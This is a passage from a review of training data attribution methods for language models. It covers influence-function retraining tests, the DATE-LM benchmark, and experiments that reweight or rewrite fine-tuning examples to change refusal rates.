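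The facts are also a less reliable test than the grammatical patterns. Removing every sentence that mentions both parts of a fact, along with many that mention only one, lowered accuracy by less than four points. Just 52 facts in the mixed corpus and 261 in Wikipedia met the condition that only the full model had learned them. Each model was trained with a single seed, so some of these facts may have met it because of noise between runs.

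### Influential sentences without the property

Sindlinger and colleagues count a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" as a miss, but it may still have helped the model learn. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this by retraining. They trained five language models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, and used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside every sentence a filter identified as containing it. They then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained again with the same starting weights and data order.

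Accuracy on new test sentences fell more than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 patterns in all five models, and the median extra fall was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences BM25 chose lowered accuracy less. Removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern also lowered it less, for the five patterns with enough examples to compare.

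The effect was also specific to the pattern. Removing the sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, and on any other pattern by a median of 0.3 points. Many of these sentences shared part of the pattern's structure. For example, a sentence in which Louise "assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him" helped the models choose between "her" and "herself" after a similar clause.

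Sentences containing the pattern made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and under 19% for 14 of the 15 patterns. EK-FAC would score poorly on a benchmark that counts only sentences containing the pattern as correct, even though retraining showed that the data it ranked highly was important. Low precision in Sindlinger and colleagues' test is therefore weak evidence that a ranking has missed the training data that caused the behaviour.

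Dai and colleagues' result supports the ranking of 60,000 sentences as a group, but not the position of any one sentence, and the scores do not predict how large an effect removal will have. The largest falls mostly came from patterns the models had barely learned. The study also needed 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours, for models roughly a hundredth the size of those evaluators usually examine.

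### Toxic data and simple baselines

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution methods on practical tasks for language models. One task is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version adds safe refusals of toxic requests to the ordinary data. These refusals look much like the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour, so removing them by mistake could make the model less safe. The methods did substantially worse on this version.

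Developers often include such refusals in their training data, so the harder version is more realistic. It is also a reason to be cautious about tests whose bad examples are easy to recognise as a group, such as the one in which RepT found nearly all the planted data.

Another task in DATE-LM is to find the training examples that support a fact. Jiao and colleagues paraphrased some of the data so that a method could not succeed just by matching words. Yu and colleagues point out that BM25, which matches words, does worse than gradient methods on DATE-LM but better on several other fact-tracing benchmarks. The wording of a benchmark's data can therefore determine which kind of method does better.

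In the third task, choosing training data, the methods select examples and the benchmark measures how well a model performs after training on them. To save computation, the pretraining version of the task continues training from a saved checkpoint for only 200 steps. This can show which data helps at that point in training, but different data might work better over a full run.

No method was best on every task. In some applications, a baseline that does no attribution, such as a language model that classifies examples, matched or beat the attribution methods. Rosser and Lee's judge model likewise did best at removing risky financial advice.

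### Whether influence functions work on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They give three reasons. Approximating the inverse Hessian introduces errors that are hard to avoid at this scale, and it is uncertain whether fine-tuning has converged. The third reason, which they consider the most fundamental, is that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

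The later retraining tests make a general "no" hard to defend. Removing the examples selected with EK-FAC lowered accuracy far more than removing random examples on every pattern that Dai and colleagues studied. On FTRACE-TREX, the examples selected with EK-FAC had a larger effect than the examples that state the facts. Yu and colleagues also improved the results greatly without changing the curvature approximation, so errors in the inverse Hessian cannot fully explain poor rankings.

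The third reason is harder to dismiss when the query is a general behaviour. An evaluator usually has to replace the behaviour with something differentiable, such as the average log-probability of some sample refusals. Training can raise that number without changing how often the model refuses. If a refusal becomes twice as likely but is still less likely than compliance, most of the model's answers will stay the same. Tests of grammar and facts measure a comparison of probabilities or a short answer, which is much closer to what the influence function estimates.

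### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, published in September 2026, examines this gap directly. Its query was the average log-probability of 300 answers that decline an unanswerable question, and its outcome was how often the fine-tuned model declined. Deleting influential examples or doubling their weight had little reliable effect, so the researchers also tried other weights. They found no consistent relationship between the weight and the behaviour, and examples with opposite scores did not reliably have opposite effects.

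They repeated the experiment, this time testing how OLMo2-7B refuses harmful requests. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher scores are safer. The original model scored 0.841. "Most helpful" and "most harmful" describe the examples' predicted effect on refusals, not their content.

| Change to the selected examples | Ranked most helpful | Ranked most harmful | Random |
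|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of the supposedly harmful ones made it slightly safer. An accurate influence ranking should have produced the opposite pattern, although the differences are small and may be noise. Deleting one group had the same effect as deleting the other.

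Rewriting the answers to discourage refusal had a large effect, much larger for the examples ranked most helpful than for random ones. The ranking had therefore found examples with an unusually strong influence on the behaviour, even though deleting them had little effect. One likely reason is that the remaining data makes up for a deleted example, whereas a rewritten answer trains the model towards the opposite behaviour. On another set of harmful requests, however, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much, from 0.792 to 0.346, compared with 0.334 for the examples ranked most helpful.

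In the safety experiment, rewriting the most helpful examples to encourage refusal also made the model refuse too much. Its score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. In the experiment on unanswerable questions, the model improved mostly on the kinds of question used as queries, and the researchers found no clear loss of general ability.

The study also tried selecting the examples that projected most strongly onto a concept direction for unanswerable questions, which takes much less computation than EK-FAC. These examples worked about as well as those from the influence ranking when the new answers discouraged declining, but much less well when the new answers encouraged it. This was probably because many of the existing answers already declined the question, so rewriting them changed little. A developer could avoid some of these unnecessary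 rewrites by checking the existing answers first.
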